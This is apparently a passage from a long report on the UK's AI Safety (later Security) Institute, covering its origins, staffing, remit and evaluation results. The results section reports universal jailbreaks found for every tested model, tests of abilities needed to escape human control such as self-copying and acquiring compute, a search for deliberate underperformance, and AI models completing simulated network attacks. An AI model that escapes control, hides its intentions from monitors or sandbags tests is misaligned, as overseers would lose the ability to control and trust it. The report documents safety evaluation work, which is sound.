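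Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested that developers report to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a unit of the British government. Reporting would be voluntary and would cover only the most general or computing-intensive new models. A developer would describe its computing use and every evaluation it had run, including tests for help with cyberattacks or weapon design. It would send increasingly complete reports before and during training and before and after release, ideally giving the government at least a month's notice of both training and release. A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports.

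In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments should not seek privileged access to companies' internal information, but two years later Whittlestone was asking for a good deal of it. She and Mulani thought developers were becoming more secretive. They wrote in the week that three leading AI companies promised the British government early access to their models, and noted that nobody had yet worked out how this would work in practice. They wanted the government to use this access as well as reports from the companies, because the government probably lacked the capacity to run some of the companies' tests, and officials could learn about a model from a report before its training had finished.

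Three people could have understood such reports, and perhaps spotted an implausible one, but they could not have repeated the tests. Mulani and Whittlestone also saw that reporting might discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities, and suggested promises about how officials would use the information, possibly including protection from liability. A government that runs its own tests depends less on such promises, because it can look for these abilities itself if the developer gives it access to the model.

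The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, called for a national AI laboratory. This seems the closest of the British proposals to a testing team, because a laboratory needs its own researchers and equipment.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

The British government invited governments, AI companies, academics and campaigners to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit produced two agreements, which assigned testing differently. Every country present, including China, backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. It gave developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations.

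A smaller group went further the next day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants:

- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

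China was not among them. The document is the chair's statement of what the participants acknowledged, planned and hoped to do, and nobody signed it as a treaty.

The participants agreed that frontier models need testing before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their own countries. A government can fulfil that role by hiring a contractor or requiring companies to hire one. The clearest commitment to in-house capacity was governments' plan to invest, "depending on their circumstances", in public sector capability for testing and safety research.

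They also planned to share results with countries where a model would be released, if they could do so safely, and to work towards common methods and eventually standards. They would explore staff exchanges and seek to help developing countries acquire testing skills. Britain contributed the new AI Safety Institute, whose immediate task was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

The companies did not promise in the statement to hand over their models. Access came through a separate understanding with Britain. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the UK's existing privileged access. Other participating governments therefore gained no right to examine the models. The participants also did not say what should happen if a model failed a test.

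Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* reported that the arrangement was voluntary. Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary later, but wanted to move quickly without waiting for laws. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that voluntary commitments would "not be meaningful without more accountability".

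Other governments differed in how far they embraced the British model. The United States was setting up its own institute, and Singapore agreed to develop tests with the British one. France pointed to its existing testing facilities and research programme. Germany was interested in the British institute and was exploring possible cooperation.

### Why ministers wanted their own testers

A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that only the developers were testing the safety of AI and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Developers were competing to build the best models fastest, so they had a reason to test their own models leniently. Wilson had made a similar argument about researchers ten years earlier and concluded that an international body of experts should judge the evidence, whereas Sunak thought the state should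 produce some of it.

One motive for government testing was ministers' fear that AI could make it easier for terrorists and criminals to build chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Another was that developers did not always know what their models might become capable of. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* therefore gave the institute the mission of preventing rapid and unexpected advances from surprising the UK and humanity.

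Sunak also claimed that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. This is a stronger argument for government staff than his point that companies should not mark their own homework, because an independent non-profit could test the models too. Testing whether a model helps with a biological weapon may require secret knowledge of such weapons, which a state has good reasons not to share with a contractor. The argument is weaker for tests of bias or misinformation, which were also on the institute's list, since academics can study those without security clearance.

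Testing let governments act before legislating. Sunak asked how the government could write laws "for something we don't yet fully understand", and presented its new capability to evaluate models as the alternative to rushing into regulation. This may explain why Britain built a testing team before it had any legal power to demand models. Sunak also said that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

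The companies made the plan feasible, since no government could have tested an unreleased model in 2023 without some cooperation from them. They had promised early access by the middle of the year, and their leaders welcomed the institute in November. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that managing the risks required "government capacity to measure and monitor" AI models. Whittlestone and Clark, the latter his colleague at Anthropic, had used much the same language in 2021. The developers' support does not prove they were generous, because voluntary testing is a small burden for them and may make compulsory rules seem less urgent.

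### How central government testers were

British policy in 2023 centred on government testers. The Bletchley testing agreement did so only in part, since governments planned to invest in testing capability but could also leave the work to others. The proposals for international institutions did not. Trager and colleagues came closest, proposing a competent regulator in every certified country that could manage one, but they expected developers or third parties to evaluate the models.

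This difference helps to choose between the explanations for the earlier omission. The arrival of testable models largely explains why ministers acted when they did, but it did not have the same effect on international plans, which again started from the climate panel, the IAEA or the aviation agency. Their treatment of national governments tended to follow from that choice. Trager and colleagues, for instance, discussed regulators' competence at length because they had copied organisations that audit countries.

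Some of these scholars also had less need than a minister to say who would do the testing. They could propose that an organisation conduct audits and leave the staffing for later, but Sunak was announcing a body that had to be ready for the next generation of models within months. In the same speech, he also proposed the expert report that Bengio now chairs, an idea inspired by the IPCC.

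## How did the UK build a testing team and turn it into an institute?

The British government's AI testing team began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. When ministers gave the Taskforce £100 million in April 2023, they chiefly wanted British companies and public services to build and use foundation models. Safety was one of its three missions, and the only one that its successor, the AI Safety Institute, had taken over by November.

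### A taskforce with three missions

Ministers had mentioned the Taskforce in March 2023 and launched it on 24 April with a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. It was to strengthen the UK's own capability in foundation models, help public services use them, and make them safer and more reliable. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and expected the first trials within six months. They cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the Taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, but her reason was that businesses and the public would then adopt AI with confidence.

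The government modelled the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Covid vaccines. An outside expert would chair it and report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

Ministers chose Ian Hogarth to lead the Taskforce. He was a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. By the time they announced his appointment on 18 June, ministers had shifted the emphasis towards safety research, which was to be a key focus in the months before the autumn summit (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). AI companies had also promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes.

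Rishi Sunak, who was Prime Minister at the time, later traced the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He told the New York Times that the pace of development "was surprising even to them", in a spring 2026 report that The Indian Express ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. His account explains the turn towards safety better than it explains the Taskforce's original plan, which was mostly about growth.

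The taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In the report, Hogarth described the mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI, and didn't mention buying AI for public services. But twelve days later, a minister's statement to UK Parliament still listed three missions: developing safety research, strengthening British AI and delivering uses for it in the public sector. The researchers would work on all three with a team of civil servants.

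### Why only the safety mission moved

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October. On 2 November, the second day of the summit, ministers published its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 2023). The Taskforce became the institute that day and kept its safety research and evaluations. DSIT kept the Taskforce's other two missions, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, as "policy functions".

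The founding paper describes this split without defending it, but its other arguments suggest reasons. It justifies government testing partly on the grounds that the state can evaluate models "independent of commercial pressures". A team that also had to make Britain competitive in foundation models would have found this hard to claim, since it might have had to report a danger in a product it was promoting. The work also required different knowledge, because officials who buy software for hospitals need to understand contracts and hospitals, while testers need to understand how models behave.

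The safety work also had a deadline, while the other missions faced no comparable time pressure. In its second progress report, published on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024.

Donelan (2023) wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee, that developers' own safety research had no common standard. She repeated Sunak's claim that only governments can run tests related to national security, and added that such tests "could have legal ramifications for private actors", a point the founding paper leaves out. She didn't elaborate, but she may have meant that a private tester who got a model to explain how to make a weapon could break the law by possessing the answer.

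The split also changed how the government used the £100 million figure. In April the government had intended the money for infrastructure and procurement, but in November the founding paper cited the same sum as evidence that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. That claim may still have been true, since other governments were spending little, but the figure probably overstates what ministers had set aside for testing.

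The UK now has institutions dedicated to strengthening British AI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the 2026 Budget gave another £140 million to one of them, the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs promising British AI companies.

### Three functions and no powers

The founding paper gave the institute three core functions:

- **Evaluations.** The institute would develop tests and run them on advanced AI systems. Early tests would cover dual-use capabilities such as help with cybercrime or weapons, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving the people in charge.
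- **Research.** The institute would study safety questions that companies and universities were neglecting, including how to design better evaluations. It would also build tools for governance, for example secure ways to train a model further on sensitive data.
- **Information exchange.** The institute would set up channels through which governments, companies, academics and the public could share what they knew about AI, on a voluntary basis.

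Information exchange is the least obvious function for a testing team. Developers had no clear channel for telling the government about their models, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell one another. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thought the institute could be a trusted intermediary. A developer that discovered a danger could tell the institute, which could pass on the warning without the commercial details. This works only if developers trust the institute to keep secrets, so it would be harder for a body that could also fine them.

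Ministers did not give the institute any such power. According to the founding paper, the institute is not a regulator and does not determine regulation. Its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, and it does not declare systems safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. The paper describes a process in which companies would respond to the institute's findings and act on risks that governments identified, but the government was still working out that process with them.

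The institute is also not a separate legal entity. The Taskforce was part of DSIT. The department's most senior official answered for the Taskforce's spending, ministers answered to Parliament for its work, and the usual Treasury controls applied, despite the promise in June that it would have the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority". Three years later the AI Security Institute still described itself as a directorate of DSIT.

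This arrangement needed no Act of Parliament, so the government could start quickly, but a minister could also shrink the institute or change its priorities without new legislation. The founding paper promised to keep annual funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money.

### One specialist in a department of 1,500

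When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants, including one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had three years of experience in the field and had paused his PhD in April to advise Donelan. The Frontier AI Taskforce quoted former Google head Eric Schmidt, who had said of AI in May that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth replied that this had to change if society was to cope with the pace of progress.

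He recruited quickly by letting people join on different terms. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the summit. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to develop tests of social effects. Others came from DeepMind, Microsoft and the AI safety research organisations Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

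The Taskforce also hired a director who knew how government works. Ollie Ilott had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, in the first year of the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth wrote that assembling the civil servants had been as important as assembling the researchers. Without such colleagues, a researcher might have spent months arranging contracts, computers and security clearance.

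Two more recruits arrived by the end of October. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence and had led a team on the ethics of machine learning at Twitter, joined to work on AI's effects on society. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on regulation, international governance and safety procedures for future models.

Leung also co-wrote the 2019 submission with Kemp and others, which proposed new UN institutions for AI and left open who would measure AI progress. In 2023 she joined the UK government's AI testing team, and in May 2024 she became the institute's chief technology officer. Her career connects the international proposals with the government testers, but this isn't evidence that she or her co-authors had national testing teams in mind in 2019.

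In February 2024 the institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) recalled that a potential recruit had told him in July 2023 that he might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, joined at the same time to lead research on societal impacts.

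### Competing without the money

The Frontier AI Taskforce had the recruiting problem that Scherer predicted in 2016. In October 2023 it said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Their pay had "ballooned", and the best-known companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn. The Taskforce conceded that it could not compete on pay, but thought it could "compete on mission" as the first team in a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

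Pay has remained a problem. By spring 2026, staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000 a year, and many had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies, according to The Indian Express. Some described their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who led the team that attacks models' safeguards, had chosen the institute over a job in San Francisco.

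The Taskforce also tried to make the work as good as work at a company. It wanted to give its researchers the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, including deep access to models and enough computing power. The American consultants proposed a similar remedy for atomic inspectors in 1946, and the institute's experience partly supports them. It attracted senior people at government pay, but it did so when public interest in AI was unusually high, and the appeal of being first will fade.

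Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* describes two jobs the Taskforce advertised in autumn 2023. It wanted a senior research engineer with excellent knowledge of training, adapting or evaluating the latest models, and a senior software engineer to build tools for the team where ordinary software was not good enough. Neither job resembles that of an official who reads companies' reports, and Mulani and Whittlestone's three readers would not have needed a tool-builder or a large computer.

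In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where many AI researchers live. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the office was meant to help it recruit from a wider pool and work closely with the American institute. Agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia provide for exchanging staff, so some people can move between institutes without leaving government work.

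### Advisers, partners and computers

The Taskforce drew partly on outsiders from the start. Three of the seven members of its first advisory board were senior national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Christiano had led a safety team at OpenAI. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was also preparing the summit for the Prime Minister.

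The security officials were there because several of the feared dangers, such as biological weapons, overlapped with their work. The Taskforce got other skills from partners. Early partners included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and ARC Evals (now METR), which had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and survive on their own. The Taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October 2023, including RAND and Apollo Research. By February 2024 it had over 20, along with 23 technical researchers of its own.

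Hogarth wanted the early institute to act as a hub, and it appears to have commissioned much of its work, but its partners helped to build tests that its own staff could run. By May 2024 these staff had tested several publicly available models for cyber, chemical and biological risks, and for how well the models could act on their own. The institute had also released Inspect, software it had built for running evaluations, for anyone to use.

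The researchers needed computing power too, since running a large model, altering it or studying how it works internally takes specialised chips. At first, the Taskforce worked with the data science team in the Prime Minister's office. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of such chips. Under the founding paper, the institute was to have priority access to the national pool of computers that included Isambard-AI. Researchers elsewhere in the public sector have long had much less computing power than those in industry, so this access may have helped recruitment as well as testing.

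### Headcount, budget and departures

Hogarth measured progress by the team's total years of experience in frontier AI research. He later switched to counting people.

| Date | Size of the team | Years of frontier AI experience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher | 3 | Frontier AI Taskforce, first report |
| September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 | Frontier AI Taskforce, first report |
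| October 2023 | Not given | 150 | Frontier AI Taskforce, second report |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | 168 | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers | Not given | AI Security Institute |
| Spring 2026 | Roughly 100 employees | Not given | The Indian Express |

A team's total years of experience rises quickly when it hires senior people, so the measure makes a new team look better than it is. It also doesn't show how much time each person gives to the government. But unlike a headcount, it reflects how experienced the staff are. In February 2024 the 23 researchers averaged just over seven years of experience, in a field where the best-known models were only a few years old.

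Growth slowed after the summit. The team's combined experience rose by only 18 years between November and January, and during that time Krueger returned to academia and Chowdhury stepped back from her role. In February, Hogarth aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. In May, he reported about half that number.

The latest staff counts, both from 2026, conflict. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total, while *Frontier AI Auditing* reported over 100 technical staff. The institute also has non-technical employees, so one figure is probably out of date or counts different people. By either count, the team is about three times as large as in May 2024, and most of the growth came after the publicity around the first summit had died down.

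Funding has also grown. The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million, compared with about $10 million in 2026 for the American counterpart. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, said the government announced a further £120 million in October 2026. That would cover nearly two years of spending at the £66 million a year reported in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

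Adam Beaumont, a former senior AI official at GCHQ, was the institute's director by December 2025. By November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had replaced him, and both signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. Leung, who had also become the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

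Tours of duty make it harder to keep testers. Term limits might have forced them out of the international organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed, and testers at a national institute can leave for better offers. A departure does less harm to an institute than to a panel of experts, because the institute keeps the tests, the software and the past results. But someone still has to understand the tests well enough to change them when models improve. Hogarth has remained chair throughout, and some of the early research leaders have also stayed, including Irving, who had become chief scientist by October 2024.

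### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Its founding paper had defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attacks such as theft or tampering. The institute does some security work in that sense, but most of its work is about how AI could harm people, so the new name fits only if "security" has its broader meaning, as in national security.

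The institute's remit had covered both safety and security from the start, so the change was mainly one of emphasis. In 2023 the institute had planned to test for bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and effects on democracy, as well as for help with weapons. In spring 2026 The Indian Express listed its subjects as cyber threats, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, with no mention of bias or discrimination.

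The institute's focus had begun to narrow before it was renamed. The tests it reported in May 2024 covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomous behaviour, but not effects on society. Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce had hired for her knowledge of social harms, had stepped back by then, although Summerfield was building a team on the subject.

The institute kept working on the topics that people usually call AI safety. In March 2025 it set out its approach to misuse and to loss of control, according to its own list of posts. In February 2026 it announced the first grants of a programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The programme had raised £27 million with its partners and was to fund 60 projects. The institute also studied how chatbots persuade people and published the results in *Science*.

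Other work fits the new name better. In December 2025 the institute described how it was working with the government to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. People already commit this crime with existing tools, so it is not the kind of surprise from rapid advances that the institute was founded to avoid.

The clearest loss was therefore research on bias and discrimination. University researchers can do much of this work, but they can't easily get access to a model before its release. An institute that doesn't study bias won't warn anyone about a biased model in time to delay the release.

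### Do recruits from AI companies think like AI companies?

The institute wants people who have worked at OpenAI or DeepMind because they know how developers train and test models. They may also have absorbed their employers' outlook. This could make them lenient towards former colleagues or companies where they hope to work next, and could affect which dangers they take seriously.

The government's safeguards deal mainly with money and jobs. The Taskforce applied DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy to all its appointments, and people who leave must follow civil service rules on taking up outside work. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. He told the New York Times that selling had been "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by spring 2026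 it looked as though it might soon be worth $900 billion.

Such rules remove an obvious reason to be lenient, but they can't change what people believe. A broader mix of staff helps more. The institute also recruits from universities and intelligence agencies, and intelligence officials have no reason to protect an American AI company. The first advisory board had the same mix, but none of its seven members came from a consumer, labour or civil liberties organisation.

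The institute's published results are unflattering to the companies, which is some evidence against leniency. By spring 2026 it had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. It shares these results with the developers so they can fix the gaps. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't tell whether it publishes its most embarrassing findings or only those a company has already dealt with.

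It is harder to judge whether the institute's choice of dangers came from AI companies, the government or both. The companies also test for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and a team recruited elsewhere might have put discrimination or the effects on jobs first. But British intelligence agencies care about cyberattacks and weapons for their own reasons, and Sunak had named both in his argument for government testing.

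Secondments carry more risk than recruitment, because a seconded employee goes back to the company. The founding paper welcomed offers of staff from companies and civil society, and described secondments as a way to keep up with developments at the frontier. A company's employee could learn how the institute's tests work and take that knowledge back to the company, which could then train its models to do well on them. NIST withholds its test images from face recognition companies to prevent this kind of training. The government's general rules on conflicts of interest apply to appointments, but they were not written for secret tests.

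Industry is happy with the institute. TechUK, which represents technology companies, asked for more money for it before the 2026 Budget, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the £120 million "a welcome win". Companies might support the institute because a good assessment from it is valuable to them, or because it can't stop them from releasing anything. Since it has no power to block a release, it has never had to make the decision that would show which explanation is right.

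Barring former company staff would be a poor remedy. In 2023 most people who knew how to evaluate frontier models worked for developers or for small non-profits that depended on developers for access. A government that refused to hire them would have had to rely even more on the companies' own reports.

### The institute in late 2026

The institute has served three prime ministers. Keir Starmer kept it after Labour won power in 2024, and Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, has given it a more public role. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee about a letter he had asked the institute to publish. The institute's directors believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

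Burnham also gave the institute the new tasks of publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting and making its experts available to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In 2023 the institute was meant to inform policy by publishing research and running tests, and its directors now brief the Prime Minister on whether the whole course of AI development is safe.

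The institute is no longer the only part of government with technical staff for AI risks. The 2026 Budget funded a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, and a £165 million biosecurity initiative with its own laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK. The government could compare the findings of several teams, but the teams will compete for the same few specialists, and some will depend on the companies for their tools.

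The institute's legal position has hardly changed since 2023, and it still gets models through voluntary agreements. In October, after reports that the White House had asked American companies to withhold their latest models, AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing them (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China, but is on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. If Parliament passes an AI law, ministers will have to decide whether the institute should enforce it, advise a separate regulator or stay out of enforcement.

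## What has government testing found, and what does it still depend on?

By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and in April 2026 it published results on a new Anthropic model within two weeks of its announcement. A panel that waits for published studies could hardly work that fast, and a developer's report on its own model can't show how a competitor's model performs on the same private tests. But AISI still gets most of these models from the companies that made them, on terms the companies set.

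### How AISI runs an evaluation

An evaluation starts with an agreement, because no British law obliges a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. The developer then lets AISI use a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some stage of its development. AISI sends requests to it through an API, an interface between programs, so the model normally stays on the developer's machines. Sometimes the checkpoint is not yet public, or the public version has different safeguards.

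AISI chooses its tests according to the danger it is investigating. For biology and chemistry, it uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on topics such as experimental design. It also asks models to write full laboratory procedures, which other AI models mark out of ten. A mark below five means the procedure lacks at least one essential component. For cyberattacks, it uses self-contained puzzles and whole simulated networks. Specialists also try to get round the model's safeguards, and some studies recruit people without scientific training to see what a model helps them do.

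The testers then connect the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, use tools and split a long job into parts. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) that an unimproved one used. A tester who skips this work will underestimate the model. AISI doesn't do it for every model, and warns that it may be underestimating what models can do.

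A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so for that report AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at each task. If a model succeeded on three of the ten, its success rate for the task was 0.3. AISI averaged these rates over all *n* tasks and took *s*/√*n* as the uncertainty of the average, where *s* is the standard deviation of the rates across tasks. This uncertainty shrinks with more tasks, so an average over few tasks is uncertain however many attempts the model gets.

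A model's test score means little without a measure of what people can do. UK AISI gave its biology questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38%. It reports that the best models beat this baseline by 60% in relative terms, which is a score of about 61%. The cyber baselines are weaker because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those.

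AISI publishes average scores, margins of error and a general account of its methods, but withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. Unlike NIST's face recognition reports, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name any model or company. AISI does name models in reports on a single model, such as those on the tests it ran jointly with the American institute in late 2024. Outsiders can download and check much of its software, but they can't repeat the private tests.

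### Two years of results

When AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, ministers led with the rise in success on apprentice-level cyber tasks, from under 9% to about 50% in two years. AISI describes an apprentice in one place as someone with less than a year's experience and in another as someone with one to three years, which makes the comparison with people loose but doesn't affect the rise itself.

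The biology results are more worrying because they include people as well as models. In one study, non-experts wrote procedures for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times higher with the model, and the true figure probably lies between 2.8 and 7.9. If the share who succeeded had been 20% in the internet group, for example, odds 4.7 times higher would mean a share of about 54% in the model group. AISI had a laboratory carry out some of the procedures to check its marking scheme. Writing a feasible procedure is still some way from recovering the virus in a laboratory, though AISI also reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

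AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model comply with many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it tested. Breaking one system took an expert 10 minutes with a method that was already public, while breaking another, released six months later, took over 7 hours and a new method. Other recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available methods. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

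A developer can report how well its own safeguards hold, but finding that protection is this uneven requires attacking every company's model. The government made less of the finding than it could have. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the longer time needed to get past safeguards as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", although AISI had compared two systems and warned that progress was uneven. The press release acknowledged that protection varied across companies but didn't name them, so a hospital or bank choosing a model couldn't tell from it which ones were worse.

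AISI also tested abilities that a model would need to escape human control. On 11 simplified tasks related to copying itself, such as passing an identity check for a financial service, the best model had a success rate of under 5% in early 2023. By summer 2025, two models had success rates of over 60%. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new computers and staying there. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that a model had deliberately done badly, and found none. The search relied mainly on what models wrote while reasoning, so it could have missed a model that hid its intentions well.

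Some of the findings were reassuring. AISI surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, people who researched political questions with AI ended up about as well informed as people who used a search engine. AISI would deserve less trust if it published only alarming results, because its budget grows when ministers are worried.

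### A simulated attack, and a harder one

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI still thought models struggled with attacks that require success at several stages. Four months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. It gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that limit.

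The test network was small and badly protected, and nobody was defending it. Models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended systems once it had network access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

| AISI reported | Simulated target | Model | Completed attacks |
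|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Spring 2026 | Company network, 32 steps | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Company network, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Industrial control system, 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
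| December 2026 | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. At 95% confidence, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview could be chance. The 12 successes in December are much stronger evidence, because a model with a true success rate below about 73% would have less than a 1 in 40 chance of such a run.

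AISI inferred from the result of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This mattered to the government because it might have been able to manage a danger confined to one company's model by talking to that company.

UK AISI's older tests had become almost too easy to measure the newest models. By May, the institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in its main cyber suite, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, the newest models failed so rarely that the institute could no longer calculate how long a task they can handle.

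So AISI built a harder network called Zero Energy, which belonged to a fictional company that did sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on defending their networks, reviewed the design. The designers had put weaknesses in AISI's earlier networks for the model to find, but they knew of none in Zero Energy. Each model started with no login details on a machine connected to the network, and had to recover a stored form of the password for the research department's chief administrator account.

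AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every run they completed. The models tested their own hypotheses about how the systems worked and built or repaired tools as needed, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier networks. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). News reports that gave a time of five hours were describing its fastest run.

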